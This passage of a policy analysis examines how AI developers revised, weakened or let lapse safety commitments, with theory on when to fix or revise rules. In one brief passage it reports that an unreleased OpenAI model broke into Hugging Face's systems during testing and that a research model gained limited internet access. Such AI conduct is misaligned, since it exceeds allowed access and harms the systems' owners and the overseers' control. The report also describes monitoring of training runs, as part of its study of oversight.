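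Their argument is convincing if the company was certain to break the promise. It is weaker if the promise made a pause even slightly more likely, or made continuing without one more embarrassing. Anthropic also had more than three options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Either would have been far less burdensome than a pause.

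Removing the broad promise did not rule out a pause. Nine months later, Anthropic halted general releases of new advanced models, although this is less costly than halting development.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding Risk Reports or Roadmaps. The timing of the clauses about competitors gives this worry some support. Anthropic widened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025 and Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. The order is consistent with imitation, but the three companies compete and could have had the idea independently.

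### Long-horizon clauses compared with operational ones

| Changes to the RSP | Weaker | Stronger | Clarifying or procedural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon clauses | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Operational clauses | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

Excluding clarifying and procedural changes, 67% of Anthropic's changes to long-horizon clauses weakened them, compared with 43% of its changes to operational clauses. If a clause's horizon had no bearing on whether a change weakened it, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 18% of the time. That figure assumes the 29 changes were independent, but four of the weakened long-horizon clauses came from the single decision behind version 3.0. Counting those four as one change lowers the long-horizon share to 58%.

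The exclusion of insiders in version 2.2 is also hard to classify. It counts as long-horizon because it concerned safeguards that were not yet in use, but those safeguards came into use eight days later. Moving the exclusion to the operational group changes the shares to 64% and 47%.

The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind cannot be added to the sample because Stelling and colleagues listed only those that lowered a score. Adding them would make both kinds of clause look weaker without showing how often either company strengthened one.

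The size of the changes supports the critics' case more than their number does. The weakened operational rules mostly concerned how and how often Anthropic tests its models and who sees the results. The weakened long-horizon clauses included the promise to pause and the commitment to security against states, which were the most expensive commitments in the policy. Anthropic had already built its ASL-3 protections when it promised to keep them, but it had not yet built the higher safeguards and doubted that it could build them alone.

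## Commitments overtaken by events or left to lapse

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that it had reached a threshold written for future models, and neither company's safety framework was fully ready. OpenAI promised in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework but had apparently not published a new version by early December. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July. Companies met some dated commitments early and others late, and let a few lapse without withdrawing them.

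### OpenAI's framework and the Astra model

On 18 August 2026, 490 days after issuing version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's own wording in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was milder, saying that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. OpenAI had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks 82 days before the announcement.

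OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused some internal work on the model |
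| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to change the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Published guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 18 November | Published an account of its safeguards from training to release |

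OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quotes two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

This long-horizon clause worked as a trigger. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it confirmed the level 25 days later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework's text supports this, since it requires the company to sufficiently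 minimise the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The tests became outdated sooner than the threshold did, and OpenAI could update them without rewording the threshold. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, so that benchmark could no longer measure further progress. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Experts then assessed the model against a well-protected browser and operating system.

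It is harder to tell how much the threshold restricted the release. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable it had broadly deployed. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work for several weeks and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

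Under the 2023 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored models again after adding safeguards and would not release one that still scored above "medium". Version 2 has no such score, so outsiders have no published rating to compare with a limit.

The framework fitted least well for models still in training, where events had overtaken its assumption that models below Critical would not need the same protection before release as those at Critical. Its general duty to minimise risk during development begins at Critical, and Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so the duty had never applied to an earlier model, including the one that caused the incident. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and it did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

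OpenAI's new rules take effect at a lower capability level. They require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

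OpenAI introduced these operational rules in blog posts while the framework stayed the same. In September it added guidelines on safety cases. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It wrote the guidelines during a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

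By November some of this had become routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. But the company presented the post as an explanation of its practices and did not call it a new version of the framework.

By 6 December, 110 days had passed since the promised rewrite. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse, because it was changing its practices every few weeks and a framework written in September might have been out of date by November. But anyone who wants to know its current rules must combine a text from April 2025 with at least five later posts. OpenAI can also change a practice described only in a blog post without revising either of its frameworks.

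### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic took the opposite approach and kept rewriting the threshold itself. The main wordings since March 2025 are as follows.

| Version of the RSP | When the threshold is met | What Anthropic attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025, lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
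| 2.1, higher threshold | AI can dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, and probably a similar case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | A list of company plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, defined as faster progress in AI capabilities and not as more productive researchers | No announced change |
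| 3.4, July 2026 | Models can replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Largely the same list |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company could rule out both of the earlier thresholds with a simple test of whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed could not be close to replacing a researcher. Passing would be much weaker evidence that a model was close, because a researcher does more than finish short programming tasks.

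By February 2026, Anthropic was relying on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. Its announcement did not mention the software tasks, but that test had probably stopped being useful, because Anthropic would hardly have needed subjective assessments if the model had still been failing the tasks.

Anthropic also changed how it handles uncertainty about a model's capabilities. Under version 2.1, if it could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the threshold takes effect when the company determines that a model could achieve the required speed-up, so uncertainty no longer automatically leads to stricter treatment.

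Version 3.4 partly makes up for this. Anthropic can now count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, and automation need only be a plausible cause. The company must also discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

The baseline changed as well. Version 3.0 compared progress with the rate from 2018 to 2024. That rate is easy to look up, but a company could exceed it just by buying far more computing power, even if AI did none of the research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) excludes that case by comparing progress with progress made without significant help from AI. However, nobody can directly observe how fast the field would now be moving without AI.

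Anthropic handled a similar problem differently in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, and it compares every new model against the same baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic compared each model with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

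### Stale, badly specified or well maintained

All three descriptions fit some part of this history. The software-task test became stale because it was useful only while models failed it. The definitions in versions 3.0 and 3.1 were badly specified, since two readers could agree on every fact about Anthropic's models and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met. Readers could find this problem without waiting for a new model.

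Version 3.4 has the best claim to being well maintained, because Anthropic reached a decision under it. On 10 November, 125 days after the version took effect, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold. The July revision had narrowed the definition, yet Anthropic still concluded that its expected progress qualified, which counts against the suspicion that it was redefining the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

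The November decision exposed another gap in the policy. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to meet the threshold by expecting faster progress, even if no current model has crossed it. Several duties apply only when the company has a "highly capable" model, so it can reach the threshold before those duties take effect.

Examples of such commitments are the mandatory outside review of significantly redacted Risk Reports and the promise to delay development if Anthropic is in the lead. That promise also covers a model the company will "imminently" develop. Anthropic may have been in that position in November, but the policy does not define "imminently". When the company updated its policy page on 2 December, it had not issued a version that clarified the term.

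Reaching the threshold also obliges Anthropic to do less than it would have under version 2.1, since security against states is now only a recommendation to the industry. The measures Anthropic lists for itself are ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards and externally reviewed Risk Reports.

The November decision fits Karnofsky's argument that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgement, since Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer risked forcing it to stop. Critics can read the same event as evidence that the company acknowledged the danger only after removing most of what it would then have had to do. One decision can't settle which reading is better. Models also improved greatly between the two versions of the policy, which may be reason enough for the different conclusion.

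### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic announced a pause in general releases 20 days after the disclosure, and the pause also affected training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, or until about 11 January 2027. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

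Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had argued for slower progress to give risk prevention time to keep up. The RSP leaves Anthropic free to pause even when the policy does not require it, and Amodei did not publicly present this pause as required by the threshold. OpenAI's pause on Astra work, by contrast, followed from a clause in the company's framework.

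Amodei also proposed a law under which developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes the company's actions as first steps that it hopes to "formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic's newest commitments, like OpenAI's, are outside its safety framework, so the RSP's amendment rules do not cover them.

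The delay may have cost less than people expected. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but it does not support the idea that investors would immediately punish a pause.

### Promises that lapsed without a revision

A company can fail to keep a dated promise without editing any document, so version histories miss these failures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, just over ten months into the four years. Leike wrote that his team had struggled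 to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

OpenAI's promise specified a percentage but was hard to check. The company did not publish how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how it would spread the 20% over four years or which projects would count. Because the total was fixed in 2023, the promised amount would be a much smaller share of the company's far larger supply today. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to have kept the promise by counting later safety work, and there would be no public accounts to check that claim against.

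In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its whole supply of computing power for research. Its new monitoring in 2026 adds about 20% to the cost of only the model runs it monitors, so the two figures are not comparable.

Anthropic was more open when it dropped its promise to define each safety level's tests in advance, because it recorded the decision in its change log. It promised instead to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, a promise that is harder to check.

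The first occasion came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic added nothing to its public log of policy updates between 14 May 2025 and 10 February 2026, and it did not revise a threshold until 278 days after activation. It may have reconsidered the thresholds internally and decided to keep them, which would satisfy the promise. Outsiders cannot tell, because the company never promised to publish the outcome.

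A smaller plan lapsed with less notice. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic said it planned to explain in a future update what its ASL-4 safeguards would involve. Version 2.2 amended only one footnote. In version 3.0, the company stopped using safety levels to define future safeguards because it had found lists of specific controls too rigid. It explained this change, but the planned description of ASL-4 safeguards never appeared in the policy.

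### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. This promise is much easier to audit than OpenAI's because anyone can check whether a document exists. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by March 2025. Six still had not published one in late 2025, and METR's lists omit the other two, IBM and Samsung.

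The deadline seems to have influenced the companies that met it. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the first days of February 2025, and Google DeepMind issued its second version six days before the summit opened. No government could penalise a company for missing the date, but public attention and the wish to have something to present at the summit were apparently enough to get most of the large American developers to publish on time.

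A company can also meet a deadline with an unfinished document. xAI published a draft at the time of the summit and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that May 2025 deadline and published the final version in August. An audit that checked only whether a text existed in February would count xAI as compliant, although the draft applied only to unspecified future systems.

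METR's count has the same limit, since it records only that a company published something. Stelling and colleagues later gave most of the frameworks low scores, which suggests that many signatories kept the promise with fairly insubstantial frameworks.

### An audit of the White House commitments

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues published a more detailed audit of the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments include testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Wang and colleagues turned them into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour.

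The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something left out a good deal.

These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company might protect its weights well but say little about how, either from habit or to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the commitments, and argue that promises should be verifiable and that companies should have to disclose how they meet them. Their case is strong, since outsiders have little reason to trust a commitment that nobody can check. For weight security, though, a confidential review by an outside expert might work better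 than publication.

The audit provides little evidence of whether the promises lasted. The companies had no fixed dates for completing, reporting on, renewing or withdrawing from the commitments, which they intended to keep in effect until regulation covered much the same issues. The administration that collected the commitments left office in January 2025. OpenAI's first place in the audit is consistent with the end of its superalignment team, because its promise of computing power for that team was not among the eight commitments.

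### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap avoids several of these weaknesses. The company publishes its safety goals, reports whether it meets them and promises to keep old editions available, so readers can see when a goal disappears. Its current policy also requires its Risk Reports to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet.

| Goal | Status | What happened next |
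|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Met by 2 April 2026 | Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects |
| Write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | Met by 2 April 2026 | Anthropic recorded it as completed |
| Find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as participants in its bug bounties | Met on 6 October 2026, 87 days before the deadline | Anthropic removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October |
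| Keep and analyse central logs of all critical AI development work | Still a plan in July 2026 | – |
| Assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings | Still a plan in July 2026 | – |

The clearest change is to the goal for the moonshot projects. Starting a project is much easier than achieving unprecedented security, so Anthropic was right to treat the launch as a first step. The new goals are at least more detailed. Anthropic had recorded no missed goals on its policy page by 26 May 2026.

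Anthropic's meeting three Roadmap goals is a good start but weak evidence about long-range promises, because none of the three was due a year or more ahead. Anthropic completed the first two within 37 days of introducing the Roadmap. Even if it set the third in February 2026, the deadline was only 311 days away. OpenAI's superalignment promise, by contrast, covered four years and failed within the first year.

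Anthropic also chooses the goals and grades its own results. It wants the goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable", which favours ones it already expects to reach. Outsiders can confirm little about an internal report on data retention. The comparison with bug bounty participants is more demanding, but the result depends on how Anthropic measures the two groups' abilities.

Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals public targets, not hard commitments, so missing one would not breach the RSP. Anthropic would still have to report the miss, which OpenAI never had to do for its computing promise. The RSP and the Roadmap also have to be kept consistent. Version 3.4 of the RSP still listed the bug bounty goal as a plan in December, two months after Anthropic had completed it.

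## Theory of when to hold a commitment and when to revise it

Economists and political scientists have studied when policymakers should keep a commitment and when they should revise it, mostly in central banking and regulation. Their work suggests that a fixed commitment is better when other people act on it in advance and the temptation to drop it is easy to foresee. Leaving room for revision is better when large surprises are likely and outsiders can tell a real surprise from an excuse.

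### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who always does what is best at the moment can get worse results than one who follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

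The general argument involves two periods. What people do in the first depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, and the best overall plan takes this effect into account. By the second period, people have already acted, so the policymaker ignores the effect and chooses a different policy. The original plan is "time-inconsistent", meaning that it was best when made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

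The problem can arise even when a policymaker has good motives and plans for the long term. It disappears only if the later policy doesn't influence what people do earlier, or if what they do earlier doesn't affect the policymaker's goals.

### A promise to pause

The same reasoning applies to a company that promises to pause development if a model reaches a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would lose the company 10 units of revenue and market position and prevent harm that the company rates at 6. Suppose also that competitors and governments would prepare more carefully if they expected the pause, and that the company values this at 7.

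1. When the company makes the promise, keeping it is worth 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, so the promise is a good one.
2. Competitors and governments decide how to prepare, based on whether they expect the company to pause.
3. A model reaches the threshold. Whatever the others did is now in the past, so a pause is worth only 6 − 10 = −4, and the company prefers to revise the promise.
4. The others can foresee this at step 2. They do not count on a pause, the benefit of 7 never arrives, and the company ends up with 0 instead of 3.

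A company that can revise its promise would do best if others believed the promise and the company then revised it. Others therefore have reason not to believe the promise, so the power to revise weakens it even before anyone uses that power.

Credibility can also be partial. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) studies "quasi commitment", in which a central bank makes the best long-term plan but abandons it with a constant probability. If everyone in the example thought the company had a 50% chance of keeping its promise, and prepared half as much, the promise would still be worth 1.5.

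It is hard to know whether any competitor or government acted differently because of Anthropic's old promise to pause. If none did, time inconsistency is a weak objection to dropping the promise. Critics could still object that the company's private interest in continuing differs from the public's interest in safety, but that problem would exist even if nobody had relied on the promise.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggest, for example, that new rules take effect only after two years.

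### Escape clauses

The exception for emergencies has to allow for surprises without letting the policymaker use them as an excuse. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a commitment can be both credible and flexible if breaking it hurts the policymaker politically. She calls this harm an audience cost because it depends on people who watch the policymaker and can punish a breach.

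A penalty for using an escape clause deters its use for small gains. If a government loses 5 units by overriding its central bank, it will not do so for a gain of 2 but will for a gain of 8. Lohmann showed in 1992 that a central banker who knows this gives way in extreme circumstances, just far enough to avoid an override. The government never incurs the penalty, yet policy still responds to the largest shocks.

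Who judges a broken commitment matters as much as how large the penalty is. Voters can punish heavily, but few follow the details closely enough to excuse a justified exception. Specialists can tell good excuses from bad ones but usually have less power. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a yearly target for the money supply. It regularly missed the target and explained why to specialists, and its reputation did not suffer. The gold standard was a much simpler commitment, and abandoning it did severe harm to the countries involved.

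Most readers of AI companies' safety frameworks are specialists. They can tell a corrected definition from a broken promise, but they can rarely penalize a company for breaking a promise. Employees may be an exception, because they can hurt the company by leaving.

A workable escape clause must also apply only in unusual circumstances. An exception for when a competitor releases a model without equivalent safeguards is a poor candidate. It could apply almost all the time, because competition is normal in the industry, and competition is also the main reason a company would want to break its promise. Anthropic's original exception, for an "extreme emergency", was closer to what Lohmann describes.

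The drawbacks of flexibility can outweigh its benefits, though. Orphanides (1999), an economist at the US Federal Reserve, found that even when discretion lets a central bank respond better to events, adopting a rule is still the best choice, but only in certain circumstances.

### Planned adaptation

Escape clauses deal with exceptions to a rule, but sometimes the rule itself needs to change because knowledge has improved. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that deliberately revised rules in this way. A programme qualified if it had committed in advance to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-evaluation.

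Only five of the 32 initiatives that McCray and colleagues examined qualified. Six of the rejected ones were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of these promises. Other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, which could easily produce churn. Still others studied the effects of their rules without changing them, which would leave outdated rules in place.

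The Environmental Protection Agency's air pollution standards show what planned adaptation can achieve. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years. The agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but it changed many standards, tightening some and relaxing others. For airborne particles, it first regulated the total amount, then particles under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to worse health effects. The reviews also gave people a reason to fund research, since better evidence could change the standards.

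All five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. Outsiders usually had to impose this arrangement, because agencies worried that changing rules often would make the rules harder to enforce and the agencies look weak.

McCray and colleagues show that planned adaptation is possible but rare. They did not test whether it makes a rule more credible. Together with Lohmann's argument, though, their findings suggest that a review announced in advance should damage trust less than a sudden change, particularly if someone other than the rule-maker assesses the evidence.

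| Condition | Favours a fixed commitment | Favours room for revision |
|---|---|---|
| What others do before the promise falls due | They make costly decisions based on it | They ignore it, or respond just as well to a conditional promise |
| Main threat to the promise | Foreseeable temptation, such as competition | Surprises that nobody could list in advance |
| Outsiders' ability to check the reason for a change | Poor | Good |
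| Cost of an unjustified change | Low, so the rules must make changes difficult | High enough to deter one |

Some parts of a framework may be better held fixed and others revised. The effect of a duty to pause depends on whether others believe the company will keep it, while the tests for whether a model has reached the threshold for pausing depend on current technical knowledge. A company could therefore fix the duty and let an independent group revise the tests.

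### A simple model of the best interval

A simple formula can show how the burden of revising and the pace of progress affect the best time between revisions. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Let K be the cost of one revision, including lost credibility. Let g be the rate at which the gap between the text and current models grows, and c the cost of each unit of gap per month. Just after a revision the gap is zero, and after T months it is gT, so the average gap is gT/2. The average monthly cost is then

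K/T + cgT/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −K/T² + cg/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

T* = √(2K/(cg)).

If K is 18 and c and g are both 1, the best interval is √36, or six months, and the average cost is 6 a month. If g quadruples, the best interval halves to three months and the lowest possible cost doubles to 12 a month, so faster progress raises the cost of maintaining a text even on the best schedule. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the average cost by only 25%.

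K should usually be higher for long-horizon commitments. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that the stronger a government's commitment to an exchange rate, the more it loses by deviating. If lost credibility makes K four times as high for a promise about future models as for a test procedure, the promise should stand twice as long, other things being equal. Cukierman and colleagues add that the prospect of this loss makes policymakers reluctant to commit strongly, so a high K can also lead to weaker promises.

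Anthropic doesn't follow this simple pattern, since it revises its RSP more often than its usage policy. This may be partly because customers need notice of usage policy changes, which raises K, the burden of making a revision. The formula explains the difference between companies less well. If only K differed, the average intervals of 128 days for Anthropic and 484 for OpenAI would mean that K was about 14 times as large for OpenAI, which is hard to believe.

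The formula also counts lost credibility only when a company revises a commitment. Kydland and Prescott argue that much of the damage happens earlier, when others expect a revision. A company that followed the formula would be using the discretion they warn about, and competitors could predict when it would next revise. The formula is therefore better suited to tests and reporting rules than to a promise to pause.

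### How much models change between reviews

The formula needs a value for g, and the best-known measure of how fast models improve is the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

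The length doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table compares this with the doubling time of about seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Time since the last review | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
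| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

If the trend holds, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold before a new AI rule took effect under the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules. A delay of a month or two would still prevent a company from changing a clause days before it applied, and the rule would be much less outdated when it took effect.

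The formula assumes that the gap grows steadily, but task length grows exponentially. The assumption still works if each doubling of task length widens the gap by the same amount, since doublings arrive at a steady rate. If the gap instead grows with task length itself, the cost of the gap builds up faster towards the end of each interval. A revision cost that gives a best interval of six months under steady growth would then give one of about four and a half months.

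Growth may also be speeding up. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 nearly doubles g and cuts the best interval by 28%, although METR used different tasks for the two estimates and warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A review schedule that suited last year's pace may therefore be too slow now.

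The gap is harder to measure than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The small change in doubling time is fairly reassuring because the formula uses the growth rate, g, and a 10% error in g changes the best interval by only about 5%.

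Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. If he is right, nobody can say whether going from one hour to two widens the gap as much as going from 20 hours to 40, and "steady growth" has no clear meaning.

Even a perfect measure of task length would show how much models have changed, but not how much more dangerous they are. METR mainly uses software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and expects time horizons for other valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover or the number of jobs AI could displace.

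*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Risk also depends on who can use a model, what they want to do and how well the safeguards work. A tenfold increase in task length could add little danger if the model still can't help with weapons, while a small improvement could let it break into a well-protected system. Task length is at best a guide to g in the formula. Danger affects c, which differs between clauses and can rise suddenly.

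### Calendar and event triggers

If progress were perfectly steady, a company could set a date for its next review or wait until the gap reached a certain size, and the review would fall on the same day. The two methods differ when the pace changes. In the earlier example, the best interval was six months, and the gap reached 6 units by then. Suppose the pace, g, quadruples and the company changes neither trigger. The six-month calendar lets the gap grow to 24 units, while the 6-unit trigger causes a revision every six weeks. The average cost is 15 a month either way, compared with a minimum of 12, because the calendar leaves the text out of date for too long and the gap trigger causes too many revisions.

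Jumps in capability favour event triggers for revising commitments. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimated time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached only about eight hours. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump could have been measurement error.

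Some AI capability gains that seem sudden take years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Annual reviews would provide several chances to notice a change that took that long.

If a real jump could come at any time, a company that reviews its commitments every six months would notice it after three months on average and six at most. Suppose the company also runs tests that catch 80% of jumps after half a month. With tests alone, it might never notice the other 20%. With both methods, the average wait is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3, or one month. In this invented example, scheduled reviews are useful mainly because they catch the jumps that tests miss.

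An event trigger works only if someone is ready to detect the event. The US National Transportation Safety Board, another programme McCray and colleagues studied, keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Authorities have implemented more than 80% of its recommendations. AI developers need tests that still work on their newest models. Before introducing harder tasks, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so a trigger set at 20 hours could have gone off too early or too late.

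Someone must also decide whether the event has happened, which brings back the problem of time inconsistency. *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Models* (2016) treats revisions as random events, a simplification it acknowledges. Companies choose when to revise, and expensive thresholds put pressure on their judgement, as Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. A date leaves less room for argument. If a company must review its policy by 1 March, outsiders can see whether it published a review by then, even if they disagree with its findings.

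## Review schedules in force and proposals for better ones

California law, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all call for a review of a company's safety framework at least once a year. Anthropic sets no date for reviewing its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it promises a new assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. Several of these documents call for earlier action if capabilities change, though few set a deadline for it. Companies seem to have met most of the deadlines that outsiders can check, but they don't have to publish many of the reviews.

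### Duties under laws and codes

| Text | Review of the framework | Notice of changes, with reasons | Updates on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | At least once a year | Companies publish material changes and their justification within 30 days | A report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
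| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | At least once a year | As in California | A report with each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Every 12 months, or sooner if events undermine the framework | Companies log what changed and why, and send the text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days | A new report every six months on a company's most capable models, with exceptions |

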